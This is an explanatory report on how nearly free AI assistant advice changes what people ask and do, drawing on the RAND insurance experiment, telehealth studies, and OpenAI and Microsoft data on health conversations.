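# How nearly free AI advice changes what people ask and what they do

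## What a consultation costs, and what changes when the cost falls

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, that answer questions in ordinary language. They are available at any hour, their basic versions are free, and users can ask the same question as often as they like. Many people now ask them for advice on health, law, money and personal life. Getting such advice used to take money or effort every time, even if only an awkward phone call, and this helped determine which questions people bothered to ask. When advice takes almost no money or effort, people may ask more questions, ask about other things, and act differently afterwards. The evidence on these changes comes from medicine, law, economics and psychology, and much of it predates AI assistants.

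### One mole, four advisers

Suppose a woman notices a dark mole on her shoulder at 11 p.m. that she has never seen before, and she wants to know whether to worry.

She could ask a dermatologist, but she would have to wait for an appointment. In early 2025, the medical staffing firm AMN Healthcare called dermatology offices in 15 large American metropolitan areas, posing as a new patient who wanted a skin exam for possible cancer. Its *2025 Survey of Physician Appointment Wait Times* (2025) reports an average wait of 36.5 days across 293 offices, with city averages from 6 days in Miami to 103 in Portland. The callers described nothing urgent, so a patient with alarming symptoms might get in sooner. According to *Opportunity Costs of Ambulatory Medical Care in the United States*, seeing a doctor takes 121 minutes on average, 37 of them in travel and 84 in the clinic. That time is worth about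 $43, more than the average patient pays out of pocket. Patients spend only 20 of the 84 clinic minutes with a physician, according to Harvard Medical School's *Paying for Health Care with Time*, which describes the same research.

Asking a friend is free and might get her an answer tonight, but she would have to wake the friend and admit that a spot had frightened her. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) found similar worries among people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, a far more serious matter than a mole. In its survey, 33% said they had feared being judged by the people they might have asked, and 26% said they had not wanted to burden anyone.

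A search engine spares her the embarrassment and takes a few minutes, most of which she spends choosing the right words and working out which pages apply to her. With an assistant, she describes or photographs the mole and gets a reply about her own case within seconds. She still has to type a little and may feel uneasy about privacy. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 26% of those who use chatbots for health were not too comfortable, or not at all comfortable, sharing personal health information with one.

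*Consultation cost* is everything a person gives up to get advice: money, time, waiting, effort and embarrassment. *Friction* is all of that except the money. Seeing a dermatologist is expensive and involves high friction. Asking a friend at 11 p.m. is free but still involves a good deal of friction.

Friction is also different from access, which is whether a person can get the advice at all. Only 26% of the dermatology offices that AMN Healthcare contacted accept Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. The rest will not take a Medicaid patient, however long she is willing to wait. Price and friction are also separate from quality, since a free, instant answer may be excellent or worthless.

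In practice, people face several of these barriers at once. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), a release on a Gallup survey from late 2025, lists the reasons recent users gave for asking an AI tool about health. On price, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not. On friction, 42% wanted help outside business hours, 21% had no time to make an appointment and 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person. On access, 16% could not reach a provider. The mix depends heavily on income. Among users earning under $24,000 a year, 32% said they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

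Small obstacles can keep people from getting advice that is free, important and already waiting for them. *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status* (Thornton, 2008) reports an experiment in rural Malawi in which nurses tested villagers for HIV at home for free. Villagers could collect their results two to four months later from tents about two kilometres away on average. Each villager drew a voucher worth between nothing and three dollars, which they could redeem when they collected their result. Of those who drew nothing, 34% collected their results. A voucher of any value roughly doubled that share, even the smallest, which was worth about a tenth of a day's wage. Some of those who stayed away may have dreaded the result, but for many the obstacle must have been slight if so little money was enough to overcome it.

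*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which 69 participants on a university course made forecasts as imaginary city managers. In some rounds they could see a recommendation, presented as coming from a personal AI, if they typed a code within a time limit of ten seconds or less. Participants obtained the advice in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 24.6% when it had ten. Part of that drop came from failed typing, since attempts fell only from 53.6% to 42.4%. Everyone also met the codes in the same order and on different tasks, so code length may not explain the whole decline. Even with the four-character code, participants did not try to get the advice in almost half the rounds, although it could have improved their forecasts.

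Price may matter less than one would expect. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compared tasks that customers ran through the paid programming interface of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Among otherwise similar tasks, a 1% higher cost was associated with only 0.29% less use. Anthropic calls the estimate preliminary, and it provides little evidence about a worried person at night who can already ask for free.

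### When a question is worth asking

A small model helps to keep these things apart. Let *q* be the chance that the answer improves what the person does, *B* the benefit if it does, and *c* the consultation cost. A person asks when

*q* × *B* > *c*.

If the mole is a melanoma that she would otherwise have ignored, *B* is very large. But *q* may be small, because most moles are harmless and she might have seen a doctor anyway. The quality of the advice affects *q* and *B*, while *c* includes friction and price. When someone has no access to advice, *c* is effectively infinite.

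One more term is needed. The *hidden cost of asking*, *h*, is harm that a consultation causes but that the person does not feel when deciding to ask. A false alarm is one example. Another is a burden on someone else, such as the doctor who must then deal with the false alarm. A question is worth asking, all told, only if

*q* × *B* > *c* + *h*.

Suppose a person has ten questions with *q* × *B* values of 100, 60, 40, 20, 10, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1, in arbitrary units, and *h* is 4 for each.

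| | Questions asked | Total benefit | Consultation cost | Hidden cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice costs 50 | 2 | 160 | 100 | 8 | 52 |
| Advice is free | 10 | 242 | 0 | 40 | 202 |
| Advice is free, but the person stops after six | 6 | 235 | 0 | 24 | 211 |

Free advice nearly quadruples the net value. The gain comes partly from no longer paying 50 for each of the two best questions, and partly from the next four, which were worth asking, but not at 50 each. The last four do slight harm, since together they bring 7 in benefit and 16 in hidden cost. The person has no reason to stop at six, because she does not feel the hidden cost, *h*.

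With these ten questions, free advice leaves her better off than advice that costs 50, unless *h* is above about 23. So anyone who thinks nearly free advice is harmful on balance must either think *h* is large or dispute the model.

Decision theory offers some support for putting the weight on *h*. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem that a rational person will always make a relevant observation before choosing, provided it is free. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* points out that a "free" observation here is one that takes no time and gives up no other opportunity, as well as costing no money. The proof relies on the fact that a person with the information can pick the best act for each possible answer, rather than one act for every case, and can still do what she would have done without it. Suppose she can make a one-dollar bet at even odds on a horse with an even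 chance of winning, which is worth nothing on average. A free tipster forecasts a win half the time, and the horse wins 70% of the time after that forecast and 30% after the opposite one. If she bets only after a favourable tip, she gains 40 cents on average half the time, so the tip is worth 20 cents. If the tip were useless, she could ignore it and be no worse off.

In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler describes the usual moral as lore, which holds that apparent exceptions merely "involve a hidden cost to learning". Wheeler thinks this lore is too simple, partly because other people react to what someone learns. In one of Wheeler's two-player games, a player earns 2 when neither side knows the facts but at most 1.5 when she alone knows them, because her opponent knows that she knows them and plays differently.

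Ahmed and Salow give a counterexample that involves only one person. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in 60 directions, and a glance narrows its position to the true one and its two neighbours. If the true number is odd, both neighbours are even, so the glance makes "even" look two-thirds likely. If the true number is even, "odd" looks two-thirds likely. Someone offered two 60-cent bets, one on odd and one on even, each paying a dollar if it wins, would sensibly refuse both before looking. After looking, she would buy the one that loses. The setting is contrived, and philosophers dispute whether evidence works this way. But if it does, true and free information can leave a careful person worse off when she cannot tell exactly what she has learnt.

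Ordinary people are further still from the theorem's rational agent, and the model leaves out at least three things about them.

People misjudge *q*. When advice is expensive, underrating a question can keep someone from asking it. If the person in the example thinks her best question is worth 40 instead of 100, she never asks it, and her net value drops from 52 to 6. When advice is free, she asks any question she thinks has positive value, so underrating one no longer stops her, but she may still expect too much of the answer. In the first experiment of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 314 participants faced six hard questions about films, and some could choose to consult an AI tool. Having that option nearly eliminated "I don't know" as a response, even when the advice was wrong. In a further experiment with 812 participants, paying for correct answers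 did not restore their caution. Someone with a mole may see a doctor because she admits she doesn't know whether it is harmful.

The hidden cost also differs between people, so an average may not describe any of them well. One person reads that most moles are harmless and goes to sleep, while another reads the same words and stays up until three in the morning checking the mole. If *h* is 0 for the first person, all ten questions are worth asking and bring a total of 242. If *h* is 30 for the second, only the best three are worth asking, and asking all ten leaves that person 58 worse off than asking none.

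One question can also lead to another, which a list fixed in advance doesn't account for. Someone who asks "Is this mole dangerous?" may go on to ask what melanoma looks like, and then about survival rates. Suppose each answer has an even chance of prompting another question, and the follow-ups are worth nothing. Each opening question then leads to two consultations on average, including itself, so its hidden cost doubles from 4 to 8, and the sixth question on the list, worth 5, is no longer worth asking.

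### Four effects of a lower cost

People who discuss cheap advice often run together four different effects, which need different evidence and need not occur together.

The most obvious effect is that people ask more questions. As *c* falls, questions further down the list become worth asking, as in the step from two to ten above. Counting conversations with an assistant overstates this effect, because some of them replace a search or a phone call that would have happened anyway.

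People also ask different questions. The model used a single *c* for every question, but some subjects are embarrassing and others are not. A person may leave a question worth 60 unasked because its *c* is 80, 10 for time and 70 for embarrassment, while still asking trivial ones. Without the embarrassment, that question would come first. *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (2026) describes mothers who moved from Facebook groups to AI chatbots for this reason. One said that a group's administrators can see the profile behind an anonymous post, and another that hostile comments hurt her even though her name was hidden. In the Pew survey, 18% of American adults said they use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. So although nearly free advice can lead people to ask more trivial questions, some of the new questions may be among the most valuable a person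 has.

Asking for advice does not necessarily change what people do. In Thornton's study, two months after the results came out, sexually active villagers who had learnt that they were HIV-positive were three times as likely to buy condoms as those who were positive but had not learnt it, yet they bought only two more on average. Those who learnt that they were negative bought no more than before. The stakes were high, but *q* was modest, at least as measured by condom purchases. Advice can also lead people to do less. In the West Health survey, 14% of recent users said that because of AI advice they had skipped seeing a provider they would otherwise have seen. Whether that is a benefit or a harm depends on who needed the visit, which the survey could not show.

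The last effect is a changed habit of asking. Benjamin Storm, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had one group answer a set of questions from memory and another look the answers up online. Both groups then got an easier set, with the internet optional. UC Santa Cruz's *the more you Google, the more likely you are to keep Googling* (2016) reports that those who had started online were more likely to go online again, even when they had to get off a sofa to use an old, slow iPod. That was one sitting in a laboratory, and a habit built over months with an assistant might be stronger or weaker. But if asking makes people more likely to ask again, a person who went from two questions to ten when advice became free might not go back to two if the old cost returned.

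## Whether easier access replaces visits or adds to them

Most evidence on whether easier access to advice replaces other consultations or adds to them comes from earlier changes that made doctors cheaper or easier to reach. Insurers record who saw a doctor, when and at what price, so the question is easier to study in medicine than in law or personal advice, where few such records exist.

*New use* means consultations that would not otherwise have happened. *Replaced use* means consultations that take the place of others. Suppose a clinic's patients make 500 visits a year, all in person. The year after the clinic adds video, they make 100 video visits and 440 in person. If nothing else changed, 60 of the video visits replaced in-person visits and 40 were new. But if a bad flu season would have pushed in-person visits up to 520 without video, then 80 replaced in-person visits and only 20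 were new. The clinic's records would be the same in both cases, so telling new use from replaced use requires an estimate of what patients would have done without video.

Asking patients is a poor way to measure whether easier access adds visits. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Health Affairs* (2017), companies selling doctor visits by phone or video put new use, meaning care that users would not otherwise have sought, at roughly 10%, based on user surveys. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, and their colleagues objected that these users were describing a choice they had never faced. Someone who has just gone to the trouble of seeing a doctor is likely to say they would have seen one anyway.

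### The RAND Health Insurance Experiment

A better method is to assign the price of care at random, so that one group shows what the other would have done at a different price. *The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) summarises the largest study to do this, which RAND ran between 1971 and 1982. RAND enrolled 2,750 families, more than 7,700 people, at six American sites and insured them for three to five years. Some families got all their care free, while others paid 25%, 50% or 95% of each bill, up to a yearly limit of $1,000, or less if their income was low.

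People who paid a share of their medical bills made one to two fewer doctor visits a year than people with free care, and had 20% fewer hospital stays. Spending on their care was 20% lower if they paid 25% of each bill and about 30% lower if they paid 95%, so most of the drop came between free care and a 25% share. Nearly all of the drop came from people who decided not to seek care. Once someone had seen a doctor, the price had only a modest effect on the care that followed.

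RAND's researchers also sorted medical conditions by how well outpatient care works for them. The table gives the percentage of adults who had at least one episode of care in a year.

| How well care works for the condition | Free care | Cost sharing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly effective, acute | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| Highly effective, acute or chronic | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Highly effective, chronic | 13 | 11 | 2 |
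| Quite effective | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| Less effective | 30 | 19 | 11 |
| Rarely effective | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Rarely effective, self-care equally good | 39 | 29 | 10 |

People who had to pay a share of the price got less care, both needed and unneeded. Free care added 20 points across the first four rows, where care works well, and 25 across the last three, where it works less well or hardly at all. These sums are rough because one person can appear in several rows. By this count, about 44% of the added care was for conditions that doctors treat effectively, compared with 53% of all care among people who paid a share. The extra care was therefore only a little less useful than the care people would have paid for.

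For most participants the extra care did not improve health. The exceptions were among the poorest and sickest 6%, who did better with free care on 4 of the 30 conditions that RAND measured. Their blood pressure fell enough to imply about 10% fewer deaths among people with hypertension. But people who paid part of the cost worried less about their health and had fewer days of restricted activity. Unneeded treatment may do some harm, which offsets part of the good that needed treatment does. Gruber (2006) argues that both sides of the American debate over health costs misread the experiment to suit themselves.

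RAND changed the price of care and left the friction alone. A family with free care still had to book, travel and wait.

### On-demand telehealth before the pandemic

Telehealth, meaning visits with a clinician by phone or video, removes much of that friction. In April 2012, a health plan for California's public employees began offering visits with Teladoc, a company whose doctors are available at any hour. *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending* (Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2017) uses the plan's insurance claims from 2011 to 2013, which covered more than 300,000 patients, to study only acute respiratory illnesses, such as sinusitis and bronchitis. It estimates that 12% of the telehealth visits replaced a visit to another provider and 88% were new. Spending on these illnesses rose by $45 a year per telehealth user.

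Ashwood and colleagues used claims data, rather than patients' accounts of what they would otherwise have done, to compare telehealth users with patients who did not use the service. They estimated that users made 12 fewer visits elsewhere for every 100 virtual visits. If every virtual visit had replaced another, users would have made 100 fewer.

This method can overcount new visits because people call a doctor about a cough in a year when they have one, while many of the people who never called were well. Unless the comparison fully corrects for that difference, some calls that replaced office visits will look new. Ibarra (2017) points out in *Virtual doctor visits may not reduce healthcare spending* that the study also covered only one company, one group of illnesses and people with commercial insurance. Teladoc's chief executive told Ibarra that only 13% of the company's visits in 2016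 were new use, nearly the reverse of the study's finding.

RAND had earlier found that 58% of visits to clinics inside shops were new use. A video visit is more convenient than a trip to a shop, and the telehealth researchers suggested there might be a "dose response", with people seeking care for more minor complaints as care gets easier to reach. Two studies of different services are weak evidence for such a pattern, but if it holds, anything more convenient than a video call could lead to even more new use.

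### When a cheaper visit saves money

Let *s* be the share of virtual visits that replace another visit, *P* the price of the visit they replace, and *T* the price of a virtual visit. Each virtual visit costs *T* and avoids *s* × *P* on average, so an insurer saves money only when

*s* × *P* > *T*.

If 12% of telehealth visits replace another visit, telehealth lowers total spending only when the average replaced visit costs more than 8.3 times as much as a telehealth visit. Ibarra gives the study's average prices as about $79 for a telehealth visit, $146 for an office visit and $1,734 for an emergency room visit, so the average replaced visit would have to cost more than $658. A hundred telehealth visits would cost $7,900 and save $1,752 if the 12 visits they replaced were all in doctors' offices.

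For telehealth to pay for itself by replacing only office visits, *s* would have to exceed 54%. If it replaced only emergency visits, 4.6% would be enough. When *s* is 12% and telehealth replaces both kinds of visit, the insurer breaks even if about a third of the replaced visits are emergency visits. Lori Uscher-Pines, one of the study's authors, therefore recommended offering telehealth to people who already go to emergency rooms with minor complaints.

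*T* should also include the cost of any further visits that a virtual visit leads to. Insurance Journal's *Telehealth Care Could Lead to More Follow-Up Visits* (2021) describes a University of Michigan study of more than 28,700 virtual and 57,400 in-person visits for respiratory infections between 2016 and 2019. Within a week, 10.3% of the virtual patients had sought further care, compared with 5.9% of those first seen in person. If the 4.4 extra visits per hundred patients each cost as much as an office visit, they would add about $6 to *T*, which is small compared with the effect of new use. The extra visits are also hard to interpret. AJMC's *Using telemedicine for respiratory infections may lead to more care later* notes that the researchers could not tell whether the first doctor had done a poor job or had rightly sent the patient on.

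The inequality includes only the insurer's costs. It leaves out the time patients save on travel and waiting, and any improvement in their health. Healthcare Innovation reports that when Ashwood and colleagues accounted for patients' time, telehealth users still cost more.

### Why later studies found less new use

*Outpatient Care Among Users and Nonusers of Direct-to-Patient Telehealth* (Cuellar, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, using 2017 claims from a large national insurer. Among 660,546 people with respiratory, urinary or eye complaints, telehealth users averaged 0.44 fewer primary care visits than nonusers, 0.45 fewer visits to retail and urgent care clinics, and 0.11 fewer to emergency rooms. These differences suggest that telehealth replaced many in-person visits.

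But the sample included only people who had at least one visit for these complaints. Telehealth users could qualify with a video visit alone, while everyone else needed an in-person visit. This creates a gap of about one in-person visit per person even if no video visit replaced an in-person one, and the three differences add up to exactly 1.00. Data of this kind can't show which telehealth users would have stayed home with a sore throat without telehealth. Cuellar and colleagues say the extent of replacement is unknown, because users and non-users may differ in ways the study could not measure.

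When patients' own doctors began to offer telehealth during the pandemic in 2020, some practices used it far more than others. Researchers could then avoid the problem with comparing users and non-users by comparing all patients at practices that used telehealth heavily with all patients at practices that used it little, including those who had never made a video call.

In *The Impact Of Telemedicine On Medicare Utilization, Spending, And Quality, 2019–22*, Nakamoto, Cutler and colleagues (2024) did this for 5.5 million people on Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people over 65. They assigned each patient to one of 576 health systems based on where the patient had gone in 2019, then compared the quarter of systems that used telehealth most with the quarter that used it least. Between 2019 and 2021–22, telehealth visits per patient per year rose by 1.26 more in the high-use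 systems than in the low-use ones, but visits of all kinds rose by only 0.21 more. Dividing 0.21 by 1.26 gives 16.7% new use and 83.3% replacement of other visits, close to the reverse of the 2017 result. Two of the researchers, Ateev Mehrotra and Lori Uscher-Pines, worked on both studies.

*The Impact of Increased Access to Telemedicine* (Zeltzer, Einav and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in Israel. It used the records of the country's largest health provider to compare patients whose regular doctors had readily adopted remote visits with patients whose doctors had not. After the first lockdown, 30% of the first group's primary care visits were remote, compared with 8% of the second group's. Better access raised primary care visits by 3.5%. If the two groups had made similar use of remote visits before the lockdown, very roughly 15% of the additional remote visits were new visits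 rather than replacements for in-person ones. Care in the 30 days after a first visit cost 5% less, so total spending fell slightly. Israeli doctors are salaried and have no financial reason to add visits, but doctors who are paid for each visit may have one.

The widest comparison is also the least precise. *Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023* (Mafi, Vangala and colleagues, 2026) used data on 3 million insured American adults to compare regions where telehealth made up 40.7% of visits in 2020 with regions where it made up 2.5%. Visits in the high-telehealth regions fell by 2.4% relative to the low-telehealth regions, and spending fell by 0.5%, but neither change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for visits runs from an 8.1% fall to a 3.6% rise, which includes the modest increase that Nakamoto and colleagues found. The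 interval for spending runs from a 13.1% fall to a 13.9% rise. Mafi and colleagues say their findings ease concerns about large increases in spending, but that interval seems too wide to offer much reassurance.

Part of the gap between 88% and 16.7% probably reflects the service. Teladoc sold an immediate visit with a stranger for a minor illness. The Medicare patients, who had more than six chronic conditions on average, mostly saw busy doctors, and Nakamoto and colleagues suggest that those doctors may have had no room for many more visits. But instant access does not always increase use by much. *Economics of a Health System's Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine for Its Employees* (2023) found that an on-demand service that a large academic health system ran for its own staff and their dependants raised the use of care only marginally. The rest of the gap may come from the method, since comparing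 users with non-users can lead researchers to attribute visits to easier access when people made them because they were ill. The 88% seems closer to the top of the range than to a typical figure.

### Whether new use is waste

New use can improve health even when the patient would have managed without it, though people often treat such use as waste. The RAND experiment found that free care helped poor people with untreated high blood pressure. Some new use surely is waste, since most colds get better without a doctor, and a service that treats colds by video will attract people who would otherwise have rested at home.

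RAND's participants did not judge the benefit of care accurately. When they had to pay, they gave up effective care in almost the same proportion as ineffective care, so removing the charge brought back plenty of both. If people judged accurately, the simple model of when to ask would lend support to the claim that extra consultations are wasteful, because those added when the price fell would tend to be the least valuable.

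Evidence on who makes the new visits is mixed. In the Medicare study, the relative increase was larger among patients who were poor, non-White, disabled or rural, many of whom have had trouble reaching a doctor. It was also larger among those without chronic illness or frailty, who presumably needed visits less. Patients whose providers used telehealth heavily took the diabetes drug metformin somewhat more regularly and made 2.7% fewer emergency visits. Spending rose by 1.6%, or $248 a patient, though that result did not hold up in all of the alternative analyses. A payer could reasonably see the extra spending as a fair price for better access or as the start of a problem, depending on how much it values the improvements.

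Replacing in-person visits isn't necessarily good news either. John Mafi, speaking to UCLA Health in *Telemedicine has not led to increased use of medical care*, called the absence of extra visits reassuring for anyone worried about costs but "more sobering" for anyone who had hoped telehealth would reach people without easy access to a doctor. If telehealth only moves existing patients' visits online, it doesn't extend care to people who had no doctor.

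Replacing a visit can also do harm if someone would have found a problem during it. Zeltzer and colleagues looked for this among urinary infections, heart attacks and bone fractures, where a missed diagnosis usually brings the patient back in a worse state. They found no sign that remote visits led to more missed diagnoses. The share of visits that are new rather than replacements determines the total number of visits and much of the cost, but judging waste also requires knowing what happened to the patients.

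### How far this applies to an assistant

Messaging a doctor is more like asking an AI assistant than a video visit is. Patients can send a message at any hour without an appointment, and American doctors receive far more messages than they did before 2020. Studies based on insurance claims miss many of these messages because doctors often answer without billing, although some health systems have begun to charge. Claims data could therefore show almost no increase in visits even if doctors were spending their evenings answering new questions.

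Like on-demand telehealth, an AI assistant is inexpensive and available at all hours. Cuellar and colleagues cite earlier research showing that most on-demand telehealth visits take place outside business hours. A limited supply of appointments may have kept new use low among Medicare patients, but an assistant has no such limit. For both reasons, a large share of conversations with assistants would probably be new use, perhaps a larger share than in any of the telehealth studies.

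In a conversation with an AI assistant, no clinician examines the patient or takes responsibility for the advice, and the assistant cannot write a prescription. A woman with a urinary infection can get an antibiotic prescribed during a video visit, but an assistant can only tell her that she probably needs one. A conversation can fully replace a visit when the patient wanted information or comfort. When she needed treatment, it either leads to a visit or replaces one she should have had.

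AI advice also comes without a bill, which changes the break-even calculation. With *T* close to zero, *s* × *P* exceeds it for almost any *s*, so an insurer appears to save money whenever a conversation replaces a visit, but the visits that conversations prompt could undo the saving. Let *f* be the share of conversations that lead to a visit that would not otherwise have happened. If all visits cost the same, total spending on them falls only when *s* is greater than *f*. Suppose that 3 of every 100 conversations replace an office visit and 5 prompt one. The conversations cost the insurer nothing, but it pays for two more visits, or $292 at the 2017 study's prices. Whether that money is wasted depends on whether those five people needed to see a doctor.

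Researchers measured *s* and *f* for Teladoc from insurance claims alone, but they cannot do that for an assistant because its conversations produce no bill and so no claim. They have to link conversations to medical records, or give an assistant to some people at random and track what those with and without it do.

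## What people ask an assistant that is always open

More than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health every day, according to *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026), a report by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. Health accounts for over 5% of all messages, and one in four of the more than 800 million regular users asks about it in a given week. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* first described the 40 million as Americans, but Axios later corrected the story.

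Most of these people ask only now and then. Two hundred million people, one in four of 800 million, ask each week. Forty million ask each day, which adds up to 280 million over seven days. The average person who asks in a given week therefore does so on 1.4 days, and at least six in ten ask on just one. These figures are rounded, and a minority could still be asking every night.

In July 2026, when OpenAI let American users connect their medical records to ChatGPT, it said that over 300 million people a week ask about health, according to IT之家's *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is about 50% more than the January figures imply, if OpenAI counted the same way both times.

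People also increasingly use ChatGPT for other kinds of advice. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines data that OpenAI released in October. Practical guidance, which covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness, rose from 26.1% of requests in July 2024 to 28.1% in September 2026, and has been the largest category since March 2025. Work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. The data come from a million messages a month, which a language model sorts by topic. OpenAI excludes business accounts, people under 18 and anyone who has refused to let it train on their conversations. People with very private questions may be more likely to refuse, so the sample could miss some of the most sensitive ones.

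### Half a million Copilot conversations

Microsoft has published a more detailed breakdown for its assistant, Copilot. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026, excluding business and educational accounts. About 22% came from the United States. Software removed names and other identifying details, and a language model briefly summarized each conversation. A classifier then sorted the conversations by what the person wanted.

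| What the person wanted | Share of health conversations (%) |
|---|---|
| General health information | 40.7 |
| Research and academic work | 11.6 |
| Help with symptoms, health worries or test results | 10.9 |
| Medical paperwork | 9.8 |
| Fitness, diet and habits | 9.0 |
| Help with a condition or its treatment | 8.0 |
| Emotional wellbeing | 3.9 |
| Finding and arranging care | 3.1 |
| Insurance and bills | 2.7 |
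| Health apps and devices | 0.4 |

Clinical scientists labelled a sample of conversations to check the classifier. Costa-Gomes and colleagues write that the labels agreed but don't give the rate of agreement. The missing rate matters most for the small categories, because a few misfiled conversations in every hundred could double the insurance figure or erase it.

Symptoms and conditions together make up 18.9% of health conversations. Academic work and paperwork together make up slightly more, so the total includes many conversations in which nobody was seeking advice about their own health. But someone who asks about the side effects of metformin may be curious or may have just started taking it, and the classifier labels such questions general information when the reason for asking is unclear. If a quarter of the general questions came from people with a personal concern, the personal share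 would be about 29%.

About one in seven of the conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone else, such as a child, a partner or an ageing parent. OpenAI has since estimated that Americans sent ChatGPT over 40 million messages a week about another person's health care during three weeks of October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) notes that this estimate counts messages rather than caregivers, and that OpenAI did not explain how it identified the messages.

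### Waiting, distance, money and embarrassment

Some patterns in these data suggest which part of the consultation cost an assistant removes, though most of them have another possible explanation.

People seem to ask AI health questions more often in the evenings and at weekends than during clinic hours. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. If people asked evenly around the clock, the share would be 62.5%, but a fairer comparison leaves out sleep. Someone awake from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. spends 44% of those hours outside clinic hours, or 60% over a whole week if clinics close at weekends. People may ask more at these times because they don't want to wait, but they may also ask more about recipes then, simply because they are not at work.

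In Microsoft's Copilot data, questions about symptoms and emotional wellbeing make up a larger share of health conversations in the evening and at night than in the morning, while academic work and paperwork make up a smaller share. But a topic's share can rise without people asking more questions about it. If Copilot had 100 conversations about symptoms and 900 about other health matters at 11 a.m., and 100 and 400 at 11 p.m., the share about symptoms would double while their number stayed the same.

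Device use follows a similar pattern, with people mostly using Copilot on computers during the day and on phones at night. On phones, symptoms are the second most common reason for a health conversation, after general information, while people do far more academic work and paperwork on computers. In *It's About Time*, an earlier study of 37.5 million Copilot conversations, Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) found that health was the leading topic on phones in every month and at every time of day. So people do ask an assistant health questions at night, but closed clinics are only one possible reason. Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out that people's mood tends to worsen through the day and that evenings leave more time to dwell on things.

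OpenAI counted health messages from "hospital deserts", places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital, and reports an average of more than 580,000 a week in late 2025. But its table of messages by state, labeled as covering a month, adds up to only about 555,000, so one of the two periods may be wrong.

OpenAI also ranks Wyoming first for its share of desert messages, at 4.15%. Wyoming sent 3,308 of the 555,000 desert messages, or 0.6%, so the 4.15% is presumably the share of Wyoming's own health messages that came from deserts. If so, deserts produce less than 1% of health messages in 37 states. OpenAI doesn't report messages per person for deserts or for areas near hospitals, so its figures don't show whether living far from a hospital makes people ask more.

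Distance can also separate a patient from the relative trying to help. OpenAI describes Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco, whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost her vision. The family blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT warned that it could be a hypertensive crisis (a dangerous surge in blood pressure) and possibly a stroke. Her mother checked her blood pressure, went to hospital and recovered most of her sight. OpenAI chose the story, so it illustrates how an assistant can help but is not evidence of how often one does.

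People ask ChatGPT 1.6 to 1.9 million insurance questions a week, including requests to compare plans, explain bills and help with claims. These questions are mostly about the price of care, and someone can ask them without finding advice too expensive. For such a person, the assistant may reduce friction by saving an hour on the phone to an insurer. The West Health survey is more direct evidence that price leads people to ask AI, because some users gave the price of a doctor's visit as a reason.

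The evidence on embarrassment is mixed. Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for health*, asked 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine using a chatbot to learn more about a medical condition they had. Each person read one scenario about a less sensitive condition, such as anaemia, and one about a more sensitive condition, such as an eating disorder. They were very slightly less keen to use a chatbot for the sensitive condition (2.75 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.83) and no more willing to share personal information. If embarrassment drives people to chatbots, they should have been keener to use one for the sensitive condition.

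This may be because people find a sensitive condition harder to discuss with a person but also worry more about it leaking, and the two worries cancel out. The scenarios also began after the patient had seen a doctor or psychologist, so the most awkward conversation was already over. The experiment therefore doesn't test what people do when they have told nobody.

Surveys suggest that many people take sensitive subjects to an assistant. In one study, nearly a third of U.S. respondents aged 18 to 29 had asked AI about substance use, about half of them at least monthly (EconoTimes, *Survey Finds 32.3% of U.S. Respondents Ages 18 to 29 Used AI*, 2026). Pew figures from 2026 show that 10% of American adults, and 20% of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support or advice (O'Sullivan, *AI as a secret confidant*, 2026). In a survey across 11 countries by the youth organisation Young Life,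 more than a third of young people said they had an AI companion, and most of those who had one found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

### The reasons people give

Asking users directly reveals more about their motives. OpenAI surveyed Americans who had used AI for their health in the previous three months. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that 55% had checked or explored symptoms, 48% had wanted help with medical terms or instructions, and 44% had asked about treatment options. It also reports that 52% mentioned being able to ask at any time of day. OpenAI says three in five American adults had used AI for their health in that period, but Axios describes the survey as one of ChatGPT users. If Axios is right,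 the share among all adults is probably lower.

Clear answers, as well as convenience, draw people to AI assistants. *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools* (Alon) reviewed 27 studies of people who used AI to look for health information. Eleven studies found that clear answers encouraged use, eight found that speed and access did, and five found that emotional comfort did. The most common deterrent, found in 13 studies, was doubt about whether to trust the answers. These counts don't measure how much each reason matters to a user. But if clarity is a large part of the appeal, some people would still prefer an assistant to a doctor who was free and immediately available.

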